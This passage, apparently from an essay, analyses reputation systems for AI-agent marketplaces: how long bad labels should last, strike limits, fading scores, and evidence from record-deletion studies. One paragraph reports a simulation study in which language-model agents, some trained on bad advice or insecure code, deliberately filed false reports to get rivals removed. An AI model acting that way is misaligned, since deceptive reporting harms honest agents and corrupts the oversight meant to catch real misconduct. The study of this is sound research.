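Missing labels do more harm. Kim and Murase build on Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, who studied donors and observers that don't always know a recipient's reputation. In the newer model, the donor and the judges can look up the recipient's label with probability *q*, and otherwise all of them treat it as unknown. Full cooperation then requires donors to help partners with unknown labels, and judges to give them good labels for doing so. A cheat with a bad label therefore still gets help whenever the lookup fails. Cooperation is stable only if

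*qb* > *c*,

so in the example at least a third of lookups have to succeed.

Missing labels unexpectedly increase the share of good labels under shunning. A donor that meets a partner with an unknown label helps and earns a good label, even if the partner's hidden label is bad, and this interrupts the spread of bad labels. With 5% assessment errors, the share of good labels rises from 50% to about 74% if one lookup in ten fails, and to about 91% if half fail.

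Kim and Murase then let donors punish bad partners instead of just refusing them. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by *α* and the partner's by *β*. In a market, this could be a formal dispute that takes the complainant some time and makes the other side lose a deposit. Cooperation is now stable if *q*(*b* + *β*) exceeds both *c* and *α*. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 4, about one lookup in seven has to succeed in the example, instead of one in three. When errors are rare, almost no agents have a bad label, so agents rarely have to punish anyone.

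Punishment also works well when judges mistake defections for cooperation, because those errors don't give honest agents bad labels. It works badly when judges assign wrong labels or when intended help often fails, because every honest agent with a bad label is then punished, and the punisher loses some of its own payoff too. In the example, with the same *α* and *β*, if every lookup succeeds and 5% of assessments are wrong, adding punishment lowers the average gain over one turn in each role from 1.9 to about 1.7. Above an error rate of about 31%, agents would do better if nobody cooperated, although the norm would still be evolutionarily stable.

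## How long a bad label should last

Under the leading eight norms, an agent clears a bad label by helping one good partner. With *b* = 3 and 5% assessment errors, even such a short-lived label is enough to stop the translation supplier from skipping a job to save 1. But if a customer pays 20 in advance and the supplier keeps the money without delivering, it misses about one act of help, worth 3, and then restores its label with one honest job. A longer-lasting label would deter this, but honest agents labelled bad by mistake would also have to wait longer to clear their labels.

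### What a good label is worth

Glynatsi and colleagues measure the loss by comparing two agents that differ only in their initial labels. Each agent's total payoff grows without limit as the games go on, but the gap between the totals settles at a fixed value, Δ*v*, because the initial labels matter less and less.

For discriminators, this gap is easy to work out. In each game, an agent is equally likely to be the recipient or the donor. If both agents are recipients, the good one receives *b* more, and both keep their labels, so the gap Δ*v* remains for later games. If both are donors, they act alike, but their new labels may depend on their old ones. Let *s* be the good agent's chance of ending that turn with a good label, minus the bad agent's chance. Then

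Δ*v* = ½(*b* + Δ*v*) + ½*s*Δ*v*, which gives Δ*v* = *b*/(1 − *s*).

When recovery is slow, a bad agent is unlikely to be good after its next turn, so *s* is close to 1 and Δ*v* is large. If *s* is 0.9, a good label is worth 10*b*.

Judges who use simple standing or stern judging ignore the old label, so *s* = 0 and Δ*v* = *b*. Labels are hardly stickier under the other six of the leading eight norms. With *c* = 1 and 5% assessment errors, Δ*v* ranges from 2.9 under standing to about 3.15 under staying, so none of the eight would deter the supplier from keeping the 20.

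### When the incentive fails

An agent that cares only about its own payoff helps a good partner if

(increase in its chance of a good label) × Δ*v* > *c*.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if this test favours the action the norm prescribes for every combination of donor and partner labels. For simple standing and stern judging, this means *b*/*c* must exceed 1 / [(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *μ*ₑ)(1 − *ε*)], the threshold given earlier.

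Assessment errors (*μ*) count twice because they take good labels away from helpers and give them to refusers. Disguised defections (*ε*) earn the same label as help, so helping improves an agent's label only when observers would have noticed the defection. Implementation errors (*μ*ₑ) make a good label less valuable because some of the help meant for its holder never arrives. A donor's own failures don't affect the test, because a donor whose help fails gets no credit but doesn't incur *c* either.

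With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, and assessment and implementation errors of 5% each, donors have a reason to help until about 61% of defections count as cooperation. If *b* is only 1.25 times *c*, that limit falls to about 6%.

The threshold applies to the ordinary temptation to save *c*. For a larger breach, the agent's whole gain from cheating replaces *c*. With 5% assessment errors, honest work raises the supplier's chance of a good label by 0.9, so Δ*v* must exceed about 22 to give the supplier a reason not to keep the 20.

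### A model of slow recovery

The same formula applies to a simple marketplace that Glynatsi and colleagues do not analyse. All agents are discriminators, and they all see the same label for a given agent. When an agent deals with a good partner, the marketplace checks the outcome with probability *d* and misjudges a checked act with probability *μ*. If it concludes that the agent defected, the agent gets a bad label. If it concludes that a bad agent helped, the agent recovers its good label with probability *ρ*. Unchecked acts and acts toward bad partners do not change the label.

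In a deal with a good partner, a good agent loses its label by mistake with probability *dμ*, and a bad agent recovers with probability *d*(1 − *μ*)*ρ*. The share of good labels, *h*, stops changing when losses and recoveries balance, so that *hμ* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *μ*)*ρ*. This gives

*h* = (1 − *μ*)*ρ* / [(1 − *μ*)*ρ* + *μ*].

The gap between a good and a bad agent closes when the bad one recovers or the good one loses its label. In each turn as donor, 1 − *s* is therefore *hd*[(1 − *μ*)*ρ* + *μ*], which simplifies to *d*(1 − *μ*)*ρ*. A good label is then worth

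Δ*v* = *b* / [*d*(1 − *μ*)*ρ*].

Cheating a good partner instead of helping raises a good agent's chance of losing its label by *d*(1 − 2*μ*). Multiplying this by Δ*v* gives the largest one-off gain that the label deters:

*b*(1 − 2*μ*) / [(1 − *μ*)*ρ*].

The checking rate *d* cancels out, as in the model by Kim and Murase in which judges see only some acts. The table uses a 5% assessment error rate. The last column is an agent's average gain over one turn as donor and one as recipient, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

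| Recovery probability *ρ* | Verified good acts needed, on average | Good labels | Largest gain deterred | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 0.95*b* | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66% | 9.5*b* | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16% | 95*b* | 0.3 |
| 0 | No recovery | Falls toward 0 | No fixed limit | Falls toward 0 |

No agent in this population ever cheats, so every bad label in the table is a mistake. Deterring the supplier from keeping the 20 requires a *ρ* of at most about 0.14, which means a bad label lasts for about seven verified good acts on average. At that rate, about 27% of agents would have a bad label at any moment.

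If bad labels are permanent, good labels eventually disappear, because an agent that loses its good label through a mistake never gets it back. If the marketplace checks every act, about half the agents have lost their good labels after 20 turns as donor, and about five in six after 100.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested permanent removal after a single report. They simulated language-model agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery, and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were bad actors, and the researchers had trained some of these on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Removal worked better in the fishery,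 where their reports were mostly accurate. The model assumes random mistakes, but the false reports were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't test the model's numbers. It does suggest that permanent penalties do the most damage where reports are least reliable.

Slow recovery also doesn't give agents with a bad label a stronger reason to behave. If *ρ* is 0.01, a good label is worth a hundred times as much as with immediate recovery, but one good act is only a hundredth as likely to restore it. The two effects cancel, so an agent with a bad label gains about 0.95*b* by helping, whatever the value of *ρ*. Murase and Hilbe likewise found that when errors are rare, cooperation under a norm with slow recovery still requires *b* > *c*, however small the recovery probability. A marketplace therefore shouldn't let a badly rated supplier take prepayments of 20 just because bad labels last a long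 time.

### Matching the duration to the stakes

If a marketplace wants at least 90% of its honest agents to have good labels, the error rate determines how long a bad label can last and how large a breach the label can deter.

| Assessment error rate | Verified good acts needed, at most | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2*b* |
| 1% | 11 | 11*b* |
| 0.1% | 111 | 111*b* |

So a label should last longer when an agent could gain more by cheating, and less time when judges make more mistakes. Mistakes also make a label deter less, which is a reason to make it last longer, but this effect is small. When the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the largest gain deterred falls by a tenth for a given *ρ*, while the number of bad labels for every good one rises elevenfold. If the possible breach is large and judges are unreliable, no duration works well, and the marketplace does better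 to reduce what an agent can take, for instance by holding the prepayment until the translation arrives.

Because of errors, any penalty sometimes falls on honest agents. If the penalty is just large enough to deter cheating for a gain of *V*, and the error rate is *μ*, an honest agent loses *μV*/(1 − 2*μ*) per job on average. For a gain of 20 and a 5% error rate, that is about 1.1 per job, more than half of the 2 that each side earns from an exchange of help. The same holds for a deposit that an agent forfeits when the marketplace concludes that it cheated. However, the marketplace can pass the deposit to the customer, whereas refusing to help an agent labelled bad loses the benefit of the exchange. Gatta and colleagues include such deposits in their model as a complement to reputation, and point out that deposits can also make honest operation more expensive and change how much effort an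 agent puts into its work.

### Why silence should not clear a label

A marketplace may be tempted to treat every job without a complaint as a good one. In the model, unchecked acts would then clear bad labels with probability *ρ*, just as verified good acts do. A bad agent would recover almost as quickly whether it did its jobs or not, and the largest gain deterred would fall to

*d*(1 − 2*μ*)*b* / [(1 − *dμ*)*ρ*],

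or roughly *db*/*ρ*. If the marketplace checks one job in ten and *ρ* is 0.1, this is about 0.9*b*, compared with 9.5*b* when unchecked acts leave the label alone.

Bad agents would also lose their reason to cooperate. At the same checking rate, one good act improves a bad agent's chance of recovery so little that the agent gains only 0.27, less than the 1 it gives up to do the job. It does better to skip its jobs and wait for the label to clear. The marketplace would have to check more than about 36% of jobs to give it a reason to help, and changing *ρ* wouldn't lower that figure.

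Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, found a similar limit for defections that pass as cooperation. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 5% assessment errors, observers have to recognise at least 37% of defections, or 16% if donors also impose a penalty of 4 on bad partners at a cost of 0.5 to themselves. In both models, the problem is that agents get credit for acts nobody has verified. A marketplace can avoid this by changing a label only after acts it has checked.

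*MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several AI agents in a debate, mostly follows this principle. It gives less weight to agents with a record of suspicious behaviour. If an agent's response contains no usable answer, its quality and suspicion records stay the same, and the missing answer doesn't count as evidence of malice. To recover, the agent has to contribute answers that are good enough and that the detector doesn't flag. However, one part of the penalty, a restriction lasting three tasks, can expire without any usable answers, because missing answers count toward the three tasks.

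Under this principle, an honest supplier that gets no orders because of its label has no way to lose the label. A marketplace could offer such suppliers small jobs and check every job. That would let an honest supplier recover without rewarding a cheat for waiting.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that agents stay in the market indefinitely and value future help as much as present help. An impatient agent might expect only about 20 more turns in each role. A good label is then worth at most 20*b* to it, the most help it could still receive. If the rest of the population is as in the table, the largest gain deterred falls from 95*b* to about 15*b* at *ρ* = 0.01, and from 9.5*b* to about 6*b* at *ρ* = 0.1. It hardly changes if recovery is immediate. Once such an agent has a bad label at *ρ* = 0.01 and *b* = 3, a good act is worth only 0.44 to it, less than the cost of 1, so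 it stops cooperating.

Impatience is thus a reason to use shorter labels and to check more often. At *ρ* = 0.1, checking one act in four instead of every act halves the largest gain this agent can be deterred from pursuing, to about 3*b*.

Cheats' ability to return under new names is another reason to keep bad labels short. A cheat that can do this loses at most the cost of restarting, however long the label on its old name lasts. That cost includes the registration fee and the business it loses while it is new. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's rating from the length of the record behind it, and a newcomer needs time to build both before customers bring it the same business. If restarting costs the equivalent of 30 and *b* = 3, making a label take more than nine or ten good acts to clear gives a cheat no further reason to behave, and only prolongs the wait for honest agents that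 keep their names.

Agents that never reform are a reason to make bad labels last longer, though a weaker one than one might expect. An agent that always cheats regains its good label only when the marketplace mistakes a defection for help. With 5% assessment errors, it has a good label about 5% of the time even if recovery is immediate. A cheat that does one honest job to clear its label and then cheats again is harder to stop, but its record differs from an honest agent's because it keeps receiving bad judgements. It therefore makes more sense to lengthen penalties for repeat offenders than for everyone.

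Ye and Steinhardt's results support this. Single reports were not enough to distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic abuse, so they scored each agent's reliability on its behaviour over time and increased the penalties for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed the same share of bad agents as the simple one, but half as many good ones.

Severe harm also calls for longer labels, because the model includes what a cheat gains but not what its victim loses. Suppose that 1% of agents always cheat and the marketplace misjudges 5% of acts. After one bad judgement, there is a 16% chance that the agent is one of these cheats. One verified good job brings the chance back down to 1%. That risk may be acceptable for another glossary, but not for access to a hospital's patient files. An agent that plans to steal the files would also deliver an honest glossary first. A marketplace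 could reasonably exclude an agent from such work for years, or permanently, while still letting it take on smaller jobs.

### When most labels are already bad

In the two-agent model, a population can recover even if most labels are bad. As long as some agents still have good labels, the others can regain good labels by helping them, and the share of good labels climbs to the level in the table. Recovery is slow with *ρ* = 0.01. Starting from 1% good labels, the population needs almost 300 turns per donor to reach 8%, half of its eventual level.

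Groups may never recover from a bad label. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which three agents each decide whether to pay into a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally among all three. In an agent market, the three could be a translator, a glossary seller and a layout agent working on the same catalogue. An exhaustive search found 128 pairs of an assessment rule and an action rule that kept cooperation high even when the pot grew very little. In all 128, an agent contributes if both of the others have good labels, but a good agent holds back if exactly one of the others has a bad label.

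Mistaken labels therefore do more damage in groups. If 95% of labels are good, 86% of groups of three contain no bad label. If 66% are good, as in the model with *ρ* = 0.1, only about 28% do.

Twelve of the 128 pairs also have a tipping point in the share of agents with good labels. Above it, the population moves toward mostly good labels, and below it, toward almost none. Populations below it get stuck because an agent with a bad label needs partners with good labels to recover. In the strictest cases, both of the other agents in its group must have good labels. If 10% of agents have good labels, that happens once in a hundred rounds, whereas an agent that needs only a single good partner would meet one once in ten.

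A simplified calculation shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose that a bad agent always contributes when both of the others are good, and that agents lose good labels only through assessment errors at rate *μ*. If errors never give out undeserved good labels, the share of good labels stops changing when

*h*(1 − *h*) = *μ*/(1 − *μ*).

At an error rate of 5%, this has two solutions, 94% and 6%. The share of good labels rises to 94% if it starts above 6% and falls to zero if it starts below. If a bad agent can also recover by contributing when only one of the others is good, the lower solution disappears, and the share reaches about 95% from any starting point above zero.

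A second chance of this kind doesn't always prevent a tipping point. Some of the twelve pairs have one even though they let a bad agent recover with just one good partner. Wei and colleagues suggest norms that let bad agents recover even when good labels are rare, or outside institutions that restore a label after a period of good behaviour.

The kind of error matters too. Wei and colleagues found the trap when 5% of deserved good labels came out bad but only 0.01% of deserved bad labels came out good. In a case they examined further, the trap disappeared when undeserved bad labels were no more than about 20 times as common as undeserved good ones. An undeserved good label makes a cheat harder to recognise, but when few good labels are left, it also gives other agents a partner with whom they can regain good labels.

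A marketplace below the tipping point may stay there even after it reduces its error rate. It could restore enough good labels at once to get above that point, and its ordinary rules would then continue the recovery. This amnesty would also give cheats good labels, but they would lose them again the next time the marketplace caught them.

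## Strike counts, fading scores and erased records

Few marketplaces set a recovery probability directly. Most count complaints, average ratings or delete old entries, and the method determines how long an agent keeps losing business after one failure.

### Serving a fixed term

One option is a penalty of a set length. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label that changes in a systematic way. In Kandori's scheme, a bad label counts down while its holder complies with the norm. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, sets out a similar scheme for agents that are patient enough. An agent in good standing has the label 0. Any breach of the norm, including one during a penalty, sets the label to *T*, and each turn of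 compliance then lowers it by one.

Two agents with the label 0 help each other. If their labels differ, the agent with the higher label has to help while the other refuses, so an agent serving a punishment term gives help without getting any in return.

Suppose both agents can help each other in the same turn, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 as before. Two agents in good standing gain 2 each per turn, whereas an agent serving a term loses 1 when it meets one of them. Each turn of punishment therefore reduces its payoff by 3, the value of the help it misses. *T* has to be at least 7 to stop the translation supplier from keeping a prepayment of 20.

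The supplier could also break the norm again while serving its term, which saves 1 but restarts the count. If it does this on the first of seven turns, it adds only one turn of punishment and loses 3, but on the last turn it adds seven and loses 21. An agent near the end of its term therefore has far more to lose than one that has just cheated. Dal Bó notes that a scheme can work with only two labels if it forgives each compliant agent at random, as Kandori allowed, and that agents then have about the same amount to lose on every turn.

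Fixed terms are slightly harder on honest agents. If 5% of acts are recorded wrongly, an honest agent is in good standing only when its last seven acts were all recorded as compliant, so about 70% of honest agents are in good standing at any moment. Under random forgiveness with the same average wait, the share is about 73%, because another error during the wait doesn't extend it as it would under a fixed term.

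Showing buyers how much of a supplier's exclusion is left can be a mistake. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, studied large societies that keep records of defaults for a limited time. A supplier with one day left on its record has nearly recovered its good name and would lose it again by cheating, so it is safe to hire. Buyers who realise this hire it a day early. The previous day then becomes the last day of exclusion, and the same reasoning applies again until no exclusion remains. Bhaskar and Thomas found that trust collapses in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in what agents gain.

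Their remedy is to tell buyers only that a supplier defaulted at some point within the period. Buyers then can't distinguish a supplier that has nearly recovered from one that cheated yesterday and has little to lose by cheating again. A marketplace could show a badge for "complaint upheld in the past year" without the date. Kandori's scheme avoids the problem differently, because a buyer also breaks the norm by helping an agent that is serving a term.

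### Counting strikes

Some platforms permanently close an account after a set number of offences. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) analyse a rule of this kind in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. Each agent's record is its number of apparent defections, or strikes. Two agents cooperate if both have fewer than *K* strikes. Otherwise both defect, so an agent that reaches *K* strikes is excluded for the rest of its life.

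A lifetime ban, like any permanent bad label, eventually reaches every honest agent that stays, so it is workable only because old agents leave and newcomers with clean records replace them. The table shows the share of honest agents in good standing if strikes come only from errors and each job has a 5% chance of producing one.

| Average working life | *K* = 1 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
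| 20 jobs | 51% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 100 jobs | 17% | 42% | 84% |
| 1,000 jobs | 2% | 6% | 18% |

A human tradesman may take years to do a thousand jobs, but a software agent can do that many in a day. A limit that seems generous for people could therefore exclude most honest agents within a week. But raising the limit, *K*, to ten strikes, for example, would let an agent with a clean record keep nine prepayments without penalty.

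In the model of Clark and colleagues, an agent also gets a strike for refusing to cooperate with an excluded partner, because its record shows only its own acts. Exclusion then spreads as bad labels do under image scoring, and allowing one more strike before exclusion can make a large difference. In one example, agents have five encounters on average and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. With *K* = 1, only 25% of agents end up in good standing. With *K* = 2, almost 99% do if everyone starts with a clean record, but only 65% do if everyone starts out excluded.

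Counting these refusals also gives agents less reason to make them. An agent one strike short of the limit loses its standing if it refuses an excluded partner. It will still refuse if cooperating with a partner that defects would lower its payoff enough. In the donation game, however, helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* whatever the partner does. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) proved in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that if records contain only an agent's own acts, this game has no cooperative equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers to follow the norm. Image scoring has the same weakness, and no value of *K* removes it.

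Strike limits do better when an agent loses a lot by cooperating with a cheat. This might happen in a joint job, where a translator whose layout partner never starts work could lose its own effort and also pay a penalty for missing the customer's deadline. In the two-sided example, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each agent, and cheating a cooperative partner gains an extra 1. If agents live long and errors are rare, a strike limit can sustain cooperation only if an agent loses more than 2 by cooperating with a partner that defects. If it loses 5, at most about 71% of agents can be in good standing. The 2021 paper shows that more complicated strategies can achieve nearly full cooperation in this example whenever the loss exceeds 1.

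The problem is easier to solve in ordinary trade, because an agent can decline a deal. Clark and colleagues show that adding an exit option can restore cooperation with records of an agent's own acts. An agent gains nothing by walking away from a partner that would have cooperated, so walking away needs no penalty. They also found that a suitable *K* always works when only one side can cheat, as when a seller takes payment before it delivers. A marketplace should therefore give strikes for broken agreements and not for declined orders. This is simpler than the fix suggested for standing norms, which requires the marketplace to store each customer's rating at the time of a refusal.

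If both sides can cheat, the record can include what the partner did, so that defecting counts as an offence only if the partner cooperated. Clark and colleagues proved that such a record is enough to support cooperation even in the two-sided donation game, and that it doesn't need to include the partner's label. Lifetime bans aren't necessary either. In one of their constructions, an agent returns to good standing after a set number of encounters in which both sides defected.

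This scheme fails if one side can move first. A badly rated agent that delivers early gives its partner the same reason to cooperate as a well-rated agent would, so its bad rating does not penalise it. Escrow could prevent this by holding both sides' contributions until each has committed.

### Windows and fading scores

A marketplace can keep strikes from building up by counting only recent ones. Suppose it excludes any agent with more than three failures in its last 20 jobs. At a 5% error rate, about 98% of honest agents are within the limit at any moment, however long they have been working, provided excluded agents can still find some jobs. But an agent with no failures in its last 20 jobs can deliberately fail three without being excluded, and can fail more once those are no longer among its last 20.

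Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score from which old feedback fades gradually. Let *r* be the total weight of good feedback and *s* the total weight of bad feedback. The score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer has no feedback and starts at 0.5. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next job will go well, assuming every success rate was equally likely before any feedback arrived. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies *r* and *s* by a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1 and then adds the new item. Old feedback never fades if *λ* is 1, and only the latest job counts if *λ* is 0.

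With *λ* = 0.9, a long run of successes brings *r* to 10, because each new success adds 1 and fading removes a tenth of the total. The table shows what happens when such an agent then fails once.

| Point in the agent's history | *r* | *s* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a long run of successes | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| After 7 more successes | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
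| After 20 more successes | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

About half the damage is gone after seven good jobs, and nearly all of it after twenty. With *λ* = 0.99, the same failure lowers the score by only 0.01, but it takes about 69 good jobs to undo half of that drop. Because the same forgetting factor sets both the size and the duration of the penalty, a marketplace that wants a large penalty to last has to add another mechanism.

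This forgiveness benefits both honest agents and cheats. If buyers hire only agents with a score of at least 0.8, an established agent loses no business after one failure, because its score drops only to 0.83. Two failures in a row would lower it to 0.76, but a cheat can space them out. If it cheats on every twelfth job and does the rest honestly, its score never falls below 0.8.

The cheat gains even more if it builds its score on cheap jobs and then cheats on an expensive one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

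Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If keeping a prepayment of 20 counts twenty times as much as failing on a small job, an established supplier's score drops from 0.92 to 0.32, and it needs 24 successful small jobs to return to 0.8. If buyers withhold help worth 3 each turn until then, the supplier loses about 72, so stealing the prepayment is no longer profitable. An honest supplier loses just as much when a file goes missing on a large job, which is another reason to hold large payments until delivery.

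An agent can also escape a bad record by waiting if the system measures the age of feedback in days rather than jobs. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, feedback fades only when new feedback arrives, so an idle agent's score doesn't change. *Anduin* uses a 90-day window. If a similar window covered complaints, a supplier could keep ten prepayments, stop trading for 90 days and return with no complaints on its record. If a beta score faded by the day, both *r* and *s* would shrink toward 0, and the idle cheat's score would move back toward a newcomer's 0.5.

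A human trader has to earn a living while waiting for a bad record to fade, but an agent's owner can switch it off at almost no cost and run another in the meantime. Measuring the record's age in verified jobs instead of time removes this exploit, though it can leave an honest supplier stuck with a bad record if no buyer will hire it.

### What happened when people's records disappeared

Some human record systems go further than fading and delete records entirely. In the United States, federal law requires credit bureaus to remove personal bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed credit files across that date. Once the bankruptcy was removed, credit scores jumped, and the people affected obtained more bank cards and higher total limits. The boost was largest for those who already looked most creditworthy.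 In the longer term, their scores fell and they became more likely to default.

Musto concluded that the removal made lenders' estimates worse, which suggests that even a ten-year-old bankruptcy contains useful information. The later defaults support this conclusion but don't prove it on their own, because higher limits also let people take on debts that are harder to repay. Either way, the flag had been keeping credit from people who would otherwise have got it, and some of them defaulted again.

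Chile deleted records on a much larger scale in 2012, when a new law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21% of the adult population. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, combined the deleted entries with data on every bank borrower in the country. They trained one set of models to predict default with the deleted information and another without it. They used the difference between the predictions to identify whose apparent risk had fallen and whose had risen, then compared how much each group borrowed before and after the deletion.

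People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The losers were mainly people who had never defaulted, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from people who had. Poorer people with short borrowing histories lost the most, since they had little else to show a lender. Zimmerman says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kind of people they aim to help.

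Of the credit studies, this one provides the strongest evidence on how deleting records harms people with clean ones, because it covers a whole market and measures losses as well as gains. However, it examines a single mass deletion. Removing a few old entries every month changes lenders' estimates much less at any one time, and borrowers who know the rule in advance may behave differently.

When a record disappears, people judging others may also rely on cruder signs of risk. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new rules barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change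 and 43% more after it.

Results from Michigan look more encouraging. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) used statewide data on people whose convictions a judge had removed from public view. Within a year, their wages rose by more than 22% relative to their earlier trend, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with little work found more. Within five years, only 7.1% were arrested again and 4.2% were convicted again.

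These results come from an unusual group of people, who could apply only after waiting at least five years and had to persuade a judge. Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. The low rate of new offences shows that this procedure picked people who were unlikely to offend again, but not that erasing everybody's record would be equally safe. The wage gain is also hard to interpret, because people may apply when they are about to look for a better job, and their wages might then have risen anyway.

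Later evidence suggests that selection is a serious part of the explanation. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied laws that cleared records for broad groups of people and found no improvement in employment on average. The main exception was work through gig platforms, which check backgrounds but often hold no interviews. Agan and colleagues suggest that a record does much of its damage early, by setting back a career in ways that are hard to repair years later.

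### When forgetting helps a market

Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?*, worked out conditions under which a credit market benefits from erasing records of default. They modelled entrepreneurs who borrow repeatedly for risky projects. Some are safer than others, and a risky borrower can improve its chances of success by making an effort that lenders can't see. Erasing defaults weakens the incentive to avoid a first one, because the punishment is milder. But a borrower whose default has been erased can borrow on better terms, alongside safer borrowers, and then has a good reputation to protect.

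In their model, the second effect can outweigh the first if borrowers are patient and a lack of effort is not too wasteful. Even then, each lender does better by using whatever it knows, so a legislator has to make all of them ignore past defaults. Consistent with Musto's findings, the model predicts that people will borrow more after the flag disappears and that some will default again. An increase in defaults therefore doesn't by itself show that forgetting was a mistake.

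Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, considered sellers whose quality changes over time. They found that when average quality is low, unlimited records always cause the market to break down, while deleting records at the right time can keep trade going. The best policy is to keep records of good conduct for a short time and records of bad conduct for a long but limited time.

An example with invented numbers suggests how permanent bad marks can stop trade. Suppose 40% of suppliers are reliable at any moment, every supplier has good and bad spells, and buyers hire only if the chance of reliable work is at least 50%. If bad marks are permanent, every supplier eventually has one. An old mark doesn't indicate the supplier's present quality, so buyers put the supplier's chance of being reliable at the average of 40% and don't hire it. Trade then stops, and no supplier can show that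 it has improved.

Suppose bad marks expire, but only after a long time. At any moment, 30 out of 100 suppliers have a mark, and only 3 of those are reliable. The other 70 include 37 reliable suppliers, or 53%, so buyers are willing to hire an unmarked supplier they know nothing else about. If marks expired too soon, more unreliable suppliers would join the unmarked group and could push the share of reliable ones back below 50%.

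Long good records can undermine this arrangement. Suppose buyers use them to identify 20 of the 70 unmarked suppliers, 19 of them reliable. Only 18 of the remaining 50 (36%) are reliable, so buyers stop giving that group a chance. Shortening good records returns the proven suppliers to the group and keeps its average reliability up, but it leaves them worse off, like the Chilean borrowers who had never defaulted.

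The result from Chile doesn't contradict this theory. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's argument for deletion is strongest where full records would stop trade, and Chilean banks were already lending on a large scale. Deletion might help a new agent marketplace, where buyers have little reason to trust anyone, more than it helps an established credit market.

### From people to software agents

Deleting complaints from a registry should harm AI agents with clean records, as it does people, because the harm doesn't depend on human psychology. Honest agents with few completed jobs lose the most, as borrowers with short histories did in Chile. Buyers may also judge agents by rough signs, such as which company built them or which model they run on, and turn away reliable agents along with unreliable ones.

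The usual reasons for letting a person's record expire apply less well to AI agents. People often change as they grow older, and a criminal record can harm someone's housing and family life as well as their income. An agent's reliability changes mainly when its owner replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or connects new tools, or when a service it depends on changes. How well a past failure predicts an agent's behaviour may therefore depend more on whether the agent has changed since than on how long ago the failure happened. The registry could shorten a penalty when an agent has changed substantially, but only after checked jobs show that the fault is gone. Otherwise owners would make trivial updates to escape bad ratings.

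The effect sizes from human studies are an even poorer guide. Michigan's wage gains depend on how employers hire, and a software agent doesn't lose skills or confidence during years of exclusion. The gig-platform finding may be the closest match, because those platforms rely on a background check much as an automated buyer relies on a rating. If a buyer's program rejects every agent below a fixed score, removing one negative entry can restore all of that buyer's business at once.

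Expungement by application is easier to adapt. Software could remove most of the paperwork by automatically reviewing every agent's record after a set number of verified jobs. But the review would have to include some of the screening that the waiting period and the judge provided in Michigan, because automatic clearance would also erase the records of agents whose owners had fixed nothing.

Deletion may be harder to enforce. Chile could order a few credit bureaus to stop reporting defaults, and a central marketplace can remove a complaint from its own pages. But buyers' agents can copy ratings before they disappear, and a public blockchain keeps old payments permanently visible. Elul and Gottardi's reasoning suggests that buyers would use such copies, because each gains by knowing more than the rule allows. A registry without power over those copies can stop counting an old failure in its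 own score, but it can't stop buyers from taking that failure into account.

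## How mistakes spread when each agent keeps its own labels

Deleting a complaint from a registry doesn't remove it from the notes that buyers' agents keep for themselves. When agents rely on their own notes, which is called private assessment, they may disagree about a supplier. They may then disagree about every agent that deals with that supplier, even if they apply the same norm and see the same acts.

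Labels are most private when an agent remembers only its own dealings and consults nobody. A rating service that tailors scores to each buyer has a similar effect, because two buyers can see different scores for the same supplier. Separate platforms are an intermediate case, since traders on one platform share a label that traders on another may not accept. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens the opposite case, public assessment, to a central authority that labels each agent on everyone's behalf. Glynatsi and colleagues call public assessment a strong idealisation and think that private assessment may describe many real interactions better.

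### One mistake among three agents

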